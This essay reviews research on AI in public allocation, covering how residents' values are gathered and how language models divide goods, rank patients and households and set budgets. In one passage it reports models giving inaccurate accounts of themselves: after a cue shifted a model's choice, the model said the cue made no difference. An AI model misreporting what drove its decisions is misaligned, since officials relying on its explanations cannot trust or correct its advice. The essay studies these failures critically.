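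The winning rule compensated players who started with less, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. That is reasonable in a game where everyone is able to contribute. A welfare programme built on the same principle would cut off people too ill to work. It could still be popular, because the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would be better for them.

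Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who tried to maximise their own returns. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of the people who tried both rules preferred the one trained on human behaviour. The rule that served only the majority lost because the minority had money that the majority needed.

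A poor minority can't make its exclusion unprofitable by withholding contributions, as a rich one can. If one player has 10 coins, three have 2, and everyone contributes everything, equal shares give each player 6.4 coins. If the three poorer players exclude the rich one from the payout, they get 8.5 each at first, but only 3.2 once the rich player stops contributing. If instead three players have 10 coins and one has 2, equal shares give everyone 12.8. The three richer players can exclude the poor one by three votes to one. They then get 17.1 each at first and 16 after the poor player stops contributing, which is still more than they get from equal shares.

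As in the Pell Grant example, the vote doesn't measure how much anyone loses. People living on the street are in the poor player's position, with few votes and nothing to withhold. The researchers acknowledge this danger, but say it was less severe in their game because poor players always outnumbered rich ones when coins were unequal. They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws do, and they want elected people to keep the final decision. A floor would be one such protection, if the council set it before the vote and a majority could not vote it away.

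### Giving smaller groups more weight

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the American public to write principles for a chatbot. The researchers tried to avoid simple majority rule. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

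Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the proportion of each group that was likely to agree with it:

score = (agreement in group A) × (agreement in group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement supported by 95% of A and 70% of B has 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. Another, supported by 85% of A and 88% of B, has 86% support overall but scores 0.75. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would pass. In effect, either group could veto a statement, because one with less than about 72% agreement in either group could not reach the cut-off.

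*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is fair for people who do not form a voting group of their own. Suppose 5% of each of two voting groups is disabled, and all the disabled members oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. The method protects people who vote alike on many statements, so sharing one urgent need is not enough to be protected.

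In this case, the public did include a principle that answers should be adapted to people with disabilities. About half of the ideas in the public's document overlapped with Anthropic's existing one, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which document they used. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Consulting the public can therefore add a concern that a developer has neglected, if enough people share it.

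The experiment shows less about how well either model followed its principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025) still described the question as uninvestigated. The principles also left the model to resolve conflicts between them, and a budget consists mostly of such conflicts. People tended to agree about how a chatbot should behave in general, but Lee and colleagues note that people who fully agree on a moral principle often disagree about how to put it into an algorithm. Residents might all vote for "help those in greatest need" and then disagree about whether that means help with rent or supported flats. A later proposal, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), combines the public's wishes with expert knowledge, which might help turn broad principles into something a housing department could use.

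### Drafting a statement and hearing objections

People can also explain their reasons and try to find a position they can all accept, instead of voting on short principles. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to help them do this. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The study involved 5,734 people in the UK.

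In a typical session, about five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting method that, unlike the Borda count, is not distorted by near-copies of a statement. Participants then ranked a few of the drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements, which the participants also ranked.

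People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Across three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions.

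To measure how much influence minority views had, the researchers used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreement and disagreement, then estimated how far each statement leaned towards each side. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, so the chance to object gave the minority influence over the text beyond its share of the group.

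Opinions still moved towards the majority more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than towards the minority (20% to 26%). Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people had moved simply because they saw more statements leaning that way. Good arguments may have persuaded them, although the experiment doesn't rule out that some gave in because a balanced statement made the majority's position easier to accept. People can also influence a statement's wording without influencing how the money is spent. A group statement about the city's $10 million could describe the needs of people on the street sympathetically and still recommend spending all of it on rent help.

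In April and May 2023, the researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. It met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the system did not check facts. If most members of a group wrongly believed that people on the street refuse housing, the system's statement could include that error.

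It is uncertain how well the results carry over to public decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says there is relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that are part of democracy, which is a good reason not to let agreed statements replace meetings. Tessler and colleagues accept that private writing loses gestures, tone of voice and the chance to get to know other people. Residents worried about a shelter on their street might gain more from an hour with someone who would live there than from a well-drafted paragraph.

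### Who was invited and who could refuse

The five designs differed in whose judgments they used, how they combined them, and who could stop an outcome.

| | Who took part | How judgments were combined | Who could stop an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues | Paid online workers | Scores used only to break ties | No participant, but the number of transplants could not fall |
| Lee and colleagues | Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations | Borda count with unequal votes | The employee choosing the destination |
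| Koster and colleagues | Paid online players | Votes for one of two rules | Nobody, though rich players could stop contributing |
| Huang and colleagues | US adults familiar with AI | Agreement multiplied across two groups | Either voting group, and the researchers through moderation |
| Tessler and colleagues | UK adults, mostly in small groups | Ranked votes before and after criticism | No single member |

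In the game, a rule's chance of being used in the final round equalled its share of the vote, so one dissenter in a group of four had a 25% chance of getting the rule they wanted. A city could hardly choose its housing policy by such a lottery, so its minorities would usually have to rely on a guaranteed minimum, a veto or an official willing to overrule the recommendation.

A representative sample may include very few of the people a policy affects most. If 1% of a city's residents are homeless, a random assembly of 200 will include two of them on average. If the assembly splits into groups of five, about 95% of the groups will have no homeless member. Such a sample suits a question about local taxes, which nearly everyone pays, but on a question about shelters it would mostly collect the opinions of people who will never sleep in one.

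The way researchers recruit people can make this worse. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a trial. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. The survey company also did not track race, so the researchers could not match the sample's racial makeup to the population's. Lee and colleagues point out that volunteers for the food charity needed free time and a car, and that many people who use food pantries have no regular access to email or a phone. A city that wants to hear from these people will have to visit shelters and pantries and pay participants for their time.

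It could also invite disproportionately many homeless people and count them as a separate group. Suppose the city proposes closing its night shelter to save money. In each of two large groups of residents, 90% agree, but only 10% of people who have slept on the street do. The proposal scores 0.81 with two groups and passes a cut-off of 0.72, but it scores 0.08 and fails when the third group is included.

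The same method would let neighbours block a new shelter if the city counted them as a separate group, so the council has to decide who gets a veto and what the veto covers. It could let people who use the shelter block its closure until they have somewhere else to sleep. It could also give the neighbours a say over where a new shelter goes, but not over whether the city has one.

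## Tests in which models divide goods or choose between people

Residents can tell a city what values its AI adviser should have, but not what values a model already has when the city buys it. Researchers have tried to find out by giving language models small allocation problems and comparing their answers with people's. These problems leave out most of what makes public spending complicated, so researchers can work out exactly which standard of fairness an answer meets.

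### Two people and three goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example in which two people share three goods. Nobody can split a good, but a good can go to no one. Call the two people Dana and Eric. Each good is worth this much to them:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Eric | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Let v_i(S) be the value that person i places on a set of goods S, let A_i be the goods person i receives, and let n be the number of people. Three common standards of fairness are:

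- envy-freeness: nobody would rather have someone else's share, so v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every i and j;
- proportionality: everyone receives at least 1/n of the value they place on all the goods together, so v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(all goods)/n;
- equitability: the gap in benefit between the best-off and the worst-off person is as small as possible.

These four divisions each do best by a different standard:

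| Dana gets | Eric gets | Value to Dana | Value to Eric | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 | 35 | Equitability |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | Highest minimum |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

In the envy-free division, Dana values Eric's good at only 20 and Eric values Dana's at 35, so neither wants to swap. In the equitable division both get 35, but Dana would rather have Eric's good, which she values at 45. That division also wastes good 2, and both would be better off under the division with the highest minimum. No division is proportional, because each person would need at least 50. Neither values any single good that highly, so each would need two goods, and there are only three.

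Envy-freeness needs no comparison between Dana's benefit and Eric's, since each judges both shares by their own values, but equitability does.

### What models propose and what they pick

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten problems of this kind, which an earlier study had put to people. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The models rarely equalised outcomes, although people often did. One problem had exactly one perfectly equal division, which 33% of people proposed. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 never did. Claude did meet another standard of fairness, envy-freeness, more often than people did (51% of the time, compared with 44%).

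Another problem was to divide three goods and 5 units of money among three people. Each person can receive one good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them respectively, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. Among human respondents, 55% proposed this division, which appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other two models'. It is not envy-free, because the third person values the first person's good at 50. Giving the third person the money instead removes the envy and leaves benefits of 45, 40 and 50, but only 13% of human respondents proposed this, and it appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers.

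The results changed when the researchers asked the models to pick the fairest division from a list of four or five. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. In the problem where GPT-4o had proposed equality once in 100 attempts and Claude never had, both now picked it more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

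A model can reveal different values when it produces an answer than when it chooses one, because producing an answer also requires a method for finding it. The models' explanations showed that they often handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. In the example of Dana and Eric, giving each good to the person who values it most means that Dana gets goods 1 and 3 and Eric gets good 2, which is the division with the highest total. Three goods can be divided between two people in 27 ways if some can go unused, and only one of these, apart from giving nobody anything, makes Dana and Eric equal. A model has to search for that division to propose it, but only has to recognise it when choosing from a list.

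Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, calls the difference a "value–action gap" and suggests that the models had trouble computing equal divisions. The evidence supports this, since even when the prompt told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17% of its answers and the other models did so less often. Current models are far better at this kind of arithmetic, so a repeat of the experiment would probably be a better measure of their preferences.

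The models were not necessarily wrong in not choosing the most equal division. In every problem but one, switching from that division to another would have helped someone without hurting anyone.

The same gap could appear in a housing department. Its AI adviser might draft an allocation that gives each flat to the household that would gain most, but rate a more even allocation as fairer when shown both. Officials who asked only for a draft would not see the second judgment, so they could also ask the adviser to choose between several allocations that someone else has prepared.

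### Asked for fairness, models raise the total

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems with up to ten people. An envy-free division is not always possible when every good has to go to someone, so they used a weaker standard, which allows someone to prefer another person's share as long as removing one item from that share would end the preference.

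Suppose one person values each of three identical items at 60 and another values each at 40. Giving all three to the first person produces the highest total value, 180, but leaves the second with nothing. Giving the second person one item lowers the total to 160 but meets the weaker standard, because the second person values the other share at 80 and would consider the two shares equal if one item were removed from it.

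When the prompt asked only for a fair division, the models mostly kept the total benefit high. The table compares them with an ordinary algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's benefits. A score of 35% for limited envy means that someone values their own share at 35% of the value they place on another person's share after one item is removed from it.

| | Share of highest possible total | Limited-envy score |
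|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Product algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm met the weaker standard every time, but its total was a few percentage points lower. The models did worst on envy when some people placed much higher values on everything than others did. This could disadvantage people who have learned to ask for little because of hardship, since their low ratings add less to the total.

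Telling the models to meet the weaker standard raised their scores, but the scores still fell as people's valuations grew further apart. Cookson and colleagues then presented the same standard as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or dividing goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores then held steady, but Claude still favoured the total. The word "fair" seems to have led the models to apply their own idea of fairness alongside the one in the prompt. A council that has chosen a standard should therefore state it as a mathematical condition, or leave the calculation to an ordinary program and use the language model to interpret what residents have written.

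The experiment probably made the models look worse than they would in practice. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning, which makes a long calculation much harder. They also limited envy considerably better in 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things such as inheritances.

### Judging one's own share

Those studies treat the model as a planner, whereas *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of the people receiving a share. The study used answers from 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of treasure among four pirates. In one example, the ten items are worth $236 to you, you receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73, and you are asked whether you find your share acceptable. Your share is proportional because it is more than a quarter of the total, or $59, but the question doesn't point this out. Some participants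 saw every pirate's share, and some were asked instead whether they would swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same questions in the same order, about 1,500 in all.

The models matched the individual person's answer between 55% and 67% of the time. A coin toss would match about half of yes-or-no answers. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because people disagree. If three out of four people accept a share, no single answer can match more than 75% of them. Larger models did no better. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored highest, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, scored lowest. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched 61% of the answers.

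Most models accepted far fewer divisions than people did. Among divisions that were proportional or nearly so, people accepted 80% when they saw only their own share and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19% in the same two conditions. When the model saw the other shares, it often preferred one to its own and rejected the division. An adviser that used this standard to predict residents' reactions would greatly overestimate the anger the city would face. It might also reject a workable compromise while seeking a perfectly fair division that doesn't exist.

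Every model accepted more than 80% of the swaps that would have left both pirates at least as well off, while people accepted less than half of them. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

The standard a model applied depended heavily on the question. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total. When they had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A department that asks "Is this offer acceptable?" may therefore get an answer based on a different standard than if it had asked "Would this household prefer another offer?" Han and colleagues recommend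 asking the model to report which standard it used.

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on questions about acceptability, but it did so by giving the most common human answer instead of learning to tell fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about swaps fell by more than 40%. They conclude that existing sets of human judgments are too small for this kind of training.

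### One kidney and two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choices between imaginary patients that people had judged for the kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues. The patients differ in ways that might affect who deserves help, whereas the people in the pirate problems differ only in what they value. All the models put the same two kinds of patient at the top, and the same two at the bottom, as people did.

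In less clear-cut choices between patients, people generally gave more weight to age than to past drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models based every choice on a single fact. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. If a housing adviser ranked families by a single fact in this way, and that fact was rent arrears, a family with arrears would lose to every family without them, however ill its children were.

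Dickerson and colleagues also used cases designed to divide opinion. In these, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had waited. Counting future working hours would disadvantage many retired and disabled patients, even if nobody had told the model to consider disability. In another set of choices, Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer dependants.

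The models also showed little of the disagreement found among people. Across 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's own answers. When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people chose it far more often than any model did.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. When coin flips were allowed, the models learned to use them, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules, reached 78% accuracy on the ordinary choices. A city that only wants to reproduce past decisions may do just as well with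 a program whose rules residents can read.

### Putting a price on lives

The most widely discussed test of this kind concerned nationality. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and required them to answer "A" or "B". The options included saving various numbers of people from different countries. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and fitted a model in which the value of every outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

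P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, using the bell curve. The researchers then described how value rises with the number of people saved, N, from country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Setting two of these curves equal gives an exchange rate between lives. For GPT-4o, saving about ten Americans was worth as much as saving one Japanese person. Mazeika and colleagues found that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. Its rankings stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or changed the labels on the options.

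The ratio is only indirect evidence of a preference between nationalities, because it also depends on how strongly the model's preferences respond to the number of lives saved. One life in country Y is worth N lives in country X when N = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a_X). If b_Y − b_X is 1.15 and a_X is 0.5, the ratio is about 10. If a_X is 2 instead, the ratio is only 1.8. A mild preference between countries can therefore produce a large ratio if the model has little preference for saving ten people over saving one.

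The results also depended on how the questions were worded. The original questions did not say what happened to the people in the other option. A critic in an online forum reran the experiment with the released code and got an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When each option also stated who would die, the ratio fell to 1.7, although the order of the countries stayed the same. The critic argued that the model may have been comparing two pieces of news rather than choosing whom to save. News that someone in the United States has been saved from malaria is partly bad, because it suggests an outbreak there. A co-author of the paper replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that letting models reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one.

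*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that Mazeika and colleagues' result did not replicate when the model could say it was indifferent. When a model has to choose, even a very slight lean can be recorded as a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the rankings were stable after small changes in wording, but a neutral option changes which answers are possible. Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

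More recent models are also easy to sway. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 which of two groups to save, such as Americans or Nigerians, or poor people or rich people. They then added a short cue favouring one group and, in a separate run, the same cue favouring the other. On average, the cues changed how often the models chose a group by 15 percentage points, while repeating the test changed it by about one point. In 44% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral, it was significantly easier to push in one direction than in the other.

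Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. Given a choice between five young people and six old people, DeepSeek usually saved the larger group, but a cue in favour of the old made it choose the young more often. In 78% of the trials where a cue backfired, the model correctly identified the cue and said that the cue had made no difference. Reasoning before answering made the models less sensitive to a user's stated preference, but much more sensitive to three examples of earlier choices. Departments often include past decisions in a prompt to show what they want, and the findings of Blandfort and colleagues are a good reason to test how those examples affect the recommendation.

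A preference inferred from such choices may not guide a model's behaviour elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which models did tasks with different consequences attached. Other language models judged the work blind and found it no better when the consequence was one the model had ranked highly. This weakens the claim that the rankings are goals the models pursue. The result is less reassuring for models used as advisers, because they can do harm just by giving the wrong answer when someone asks them to choose.

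### From treasure to public money

Everyone in these tests appears in the prompt, with a stated value or a description, and the options are fixed. The tests can therefore show that a model gives a group too little weight, but they cannot show that a city's records omit the group or that nobody proposed the help it needed. The division problems also leave out need and past disadvantage, which are often the main reasons for a public programme. A model that favours the highest total value when people differ only in how much they value an item might give more weight to the worst off if it knew that one person slept outdoors.

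The human answers are also a limited guide. Most participants came from the United States and other Western countries, and an answer that most of them gave isn't necessarily right.

Bad results in these tests are more informative than good ones. If one added sentence can change whom a model would save, there is little reason to expect it to be steady when the prompt contains forty pages of case notes and a covering email from the mayor. A good result is weaker evidence because the real task may raise problems that the test left out. The city could run a similar test on its own question, telling the adviser in one run that the mayor prefers rent help and in another that the mayor prefers supported flats. If the recommendation follows the mayor's stated preference each time, the council can learn very little from it about the two programmes.

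## Tests in which models set budgets, choose policies and rank households

Researchers who give models realistic government work compare the answers with benchmarks such as what governments already spend, what an expert would choose or what caseworkers did. They need these benchmarks because nobody can calculate whether a national budget is right, in the way a researcher can calculate whether dividing three goods between two people leaves either envying the other. A model's answers can look sensible against one benchmark and badly wrong against another.

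### A national budget in percentages

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide each country's social budget six times, which produced 48 allocations. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers compared the averages with approximate European spending shares from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU's statistics office.

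Pensions received 15.3% of the money in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, while the reference share was 40% to 45%. Housing received between 8% and 9%, about four times its reference share of 2%, although the researchers had expected the models to neglect it. They concluded that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than they reflect actual budgets.

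The two sets of percentages cover different spending areas. The reference consists of pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, which together take nearly all the money. The prompt also required models to fund education, justice, the environment, migration and several other areas, which received about 40% of the total. Any answer that funded education was therefore bound to fall short of the reference on pensions. The table makes a fairer comparison by using only the five areas that appear in both lists. It compares the paper's averages with the midpoints of the reference ranges, using Spain's figures for pensions and housing.

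| | Models, share of whole budget | Reference, share of whole budget | Models, share of the five areas | Reference, share of the five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The apparent shortfalls in health and family spending disappear. Pensions still get only about half their reference share, and housing goes from about four times its reference share to six times.

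The list of budget lines may explain part of what remains. Five of the 72 lines were for pensions and seven were for housing, so a model that gave every line the same amount would have put 7% into pensions and 10% into housing. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9%, close to an equal split, and the four models' average for housing was slightly below the 10% that an equal split would give. The models may therefore have started from roughly equal lines and adjusted them, without giving housing special priority. Dividing pensions into ten lines and checking whether their share rises would test this.

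The same problem affects the finding that looks most like exclusion. Services for unaccompanied minors and for integrating ethnic minorities each stayed below about 1% of the budget, which the researchers attribute to bias in the training data. But an equal split would have given each budget line only 1.4%, and a small group may not need a large share. For Germany, the models gave migration and integration an average of 3.5%, or $42 billion, which would be about $21,000 for each of the two million refugees in the prompt if all of it went to them. The percentages don't show whether this is enough, because that depends on what the refugees need and what it costs.

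Existing spending is not a moral standard. A model could match it closely by copying Spain's budget, including its particularly low spending on housing. The comparison is more useful for checking whether the models' budgets are realistic. Spain spends about 12.6% of its national income on pensions, or roughly $189 billion on the prompt's figures, while the models' average budget would leave about $60 billion for them. A government that adopted this plan next year would break its promises to millions of pensioners. However, the prompt did not give current spending or mention that existing pensions had to be paid, so a person might also have treated the task as designing a welfare state from scratch.

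The statistics also have a problem. To check whether the models differed, the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results together and compares the models' average ranks. With six runs from each of four models, its statistic, H, cannot exceed 21.6, or 23 if some results are tied, but the paper reports values of up to 49.5. For comparisons between two models, it reports a statistic, U, of up to 628, when the maximum for six runs each is 36. These figures would be possible if the researchers had counted every budget line in every run as a separate result, which gives 30 results per model for pensions. But the five lines from one run are not independent, so the reported significance levels are unreliable.

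The models differed most on pensions. Claude gave pensions between 24% and 26% in every run for Spain, while GPT-4o averaged 7.9% and varied too little for any of its runs to come close. If the two models did not really differ, their runs would separate this completely by chance only 2 times in 924.

Some of the most useful results don't depend on comparison with a reference budget. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests, a difference of about $66 billion that a finance ministry would have missed if it had asked only once. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also proposed almost the same budget for Spain as for Germany, although the prompts described different problems. Claude's budgets varied more between the two countries, putting pensions ahead of health in Spain and health ahead of pensions in Germany.

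### Experts and four ways to help

Experts can judge policies that no government has tried, which can't be evaluated by comparison with current budgets. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models choose the same policies on homelessness as local experts. It uses 170 scenarios in which a charity faces a dilemma: 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and 10 that are not tied to a city. Each scenario offers four policies, labelled with the capabilities on Martha Nussbaum's list that each policy is meant to restore.

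Six models chose the policy they would recommend. Most pairs made the same choice 70% to 80% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The smallest model, Granite 3.1 8B, agreed less with the others. One expert each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the options in ten local scenarios and the ten general ones. The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with two of these experts, and the two experts with each other.

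| | Same first choice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert, local scenarios | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert, local scenarios | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert, general scenarios | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert, general scenarios | 60% | 0.33 |
| The two experts, general scenarios | 40% | 0.07 |

The rank correlation is the share of pairs of options that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The experts' correlation of 0.07 means that they ordered just over half the pairs the same way, which is barely better than chance. Every row covers only ten scenarios, so the difference between 60% and 40% is two scenarios, too few to show that GPT-4.1 agrees with experts better than they agree with each other. When two experts disagree this much, no model can agree closely with both,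 so a claim that a model "matches expert judgement" means little unless it specifies which expert.

When the experts and GPT-4.1 disagreed, the experts more often chose policies that helped people plan their own lives or belong to a community, while GPT-4.1 favoured policies that protected life and health. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the expert preferred grants to turn other buildings into homes, and GPT-4.1 preferred a supervised car park. In a scenario about open drug use in Johannesburg, the expert's first choice was a surge in policing. GPT-4.1 ranked policing last and chose a supervised place to take drugs, because it would save the most lives.

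Le Coz and colleagues regard this as a bias towards immediate safety. That criticism is fair in South Bend, since a car park leaves people in their cars. It is hard to call the model's Johannesburg answer a mistake just because a local expert disagreed, as nobody asked the people using drugs there which option they would prefer. Telling four other models to consider the local setting brought their choices closer to the Johannesburg expert's, but that is an improvement only if the expert was right.

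The researchers wrote one scenario by hand. GPT-4.1 generated the others, including the four policies in each, so experts could choose only among its proposals in those scenarios. GPT-4.1 was also the model compared with the experts, and its own proposals may well be easier for it to judge.

Le Coz and colleagues then simulated the effects of the chosen policies in three Barcelona scenarios where the expert and GPT-4.1 had made different first choices. The simulations covered 80 people for the equivalent of two months. GPT-4.1's policies did at least slightly better on all four groups of needs: physical needs, safety, belonging and self-esteem. Most of the advantages were tiny. In one scenario, safety rose by 0.031 with the model's policy and 0.030 with the expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

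The simulation is weak evidence that the model chose better. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read each policy and determined how it would change people's behaviour and the satisfaction they got from it, so the results depend heavily on its assumptions about these policies. Two months is also too short for the benefits of job training to appear, so the simulation would tend to favour policies that work quickly.

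### From pairs of households to a waiting list

St. Louis has better data, including records of real households, their official vulnerability scores and the help they received. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Models tend to rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers asked them to compare two households at a time and combined the answers into a ranking using a method called Rank Centrality.

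Suppose a model prefers household A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons, A to C in 9, and B to C in 6. A program takes a random walk among the three. At each step it moves to one of the other households, with a probability proportional to how often that household beat the current one. From A it goes to B two-thirds of the time, because B beat A twice and C beat A once. In the long run, the program spends 39% of its time at A, 36% at B and 25% at C, so A ranks first. The 698 families form 243,253 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about a random 40% of them in each run.

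Two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, each ranked every group twice. The table gives the correlations between each model's two runs, and between each run and the VI-SPDAT, the housing score that St. Louis used. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, unrelated ones 0 and reversed ones −1.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
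| DeepSeek, first run and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and official score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and official score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family near the top of the list in one run could easily be near the bottom in another, although nothing about it had changed. Each run used a different sample of pairs, which accounts for some of the difference. But each run compared every family with about 280 others, so a model that judged consistently who was worse off should have produced much more similar lists.

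Both models mostly disagreed with the official score. Llama tended to rank high-scoring households slightly lower, while DeepSeek tended to rank them slightly higher. The researchers also compared eight other models, most of them much larger, on ten pairs of households. When these models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the household with the better prospects, while GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the one at greater risk. Without the predictions, each model usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again, but favoured the household at greater risk in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as lay participants had in an earlier experiment. A city that switched to another supplier's model could therefore change its priorities without a vote.

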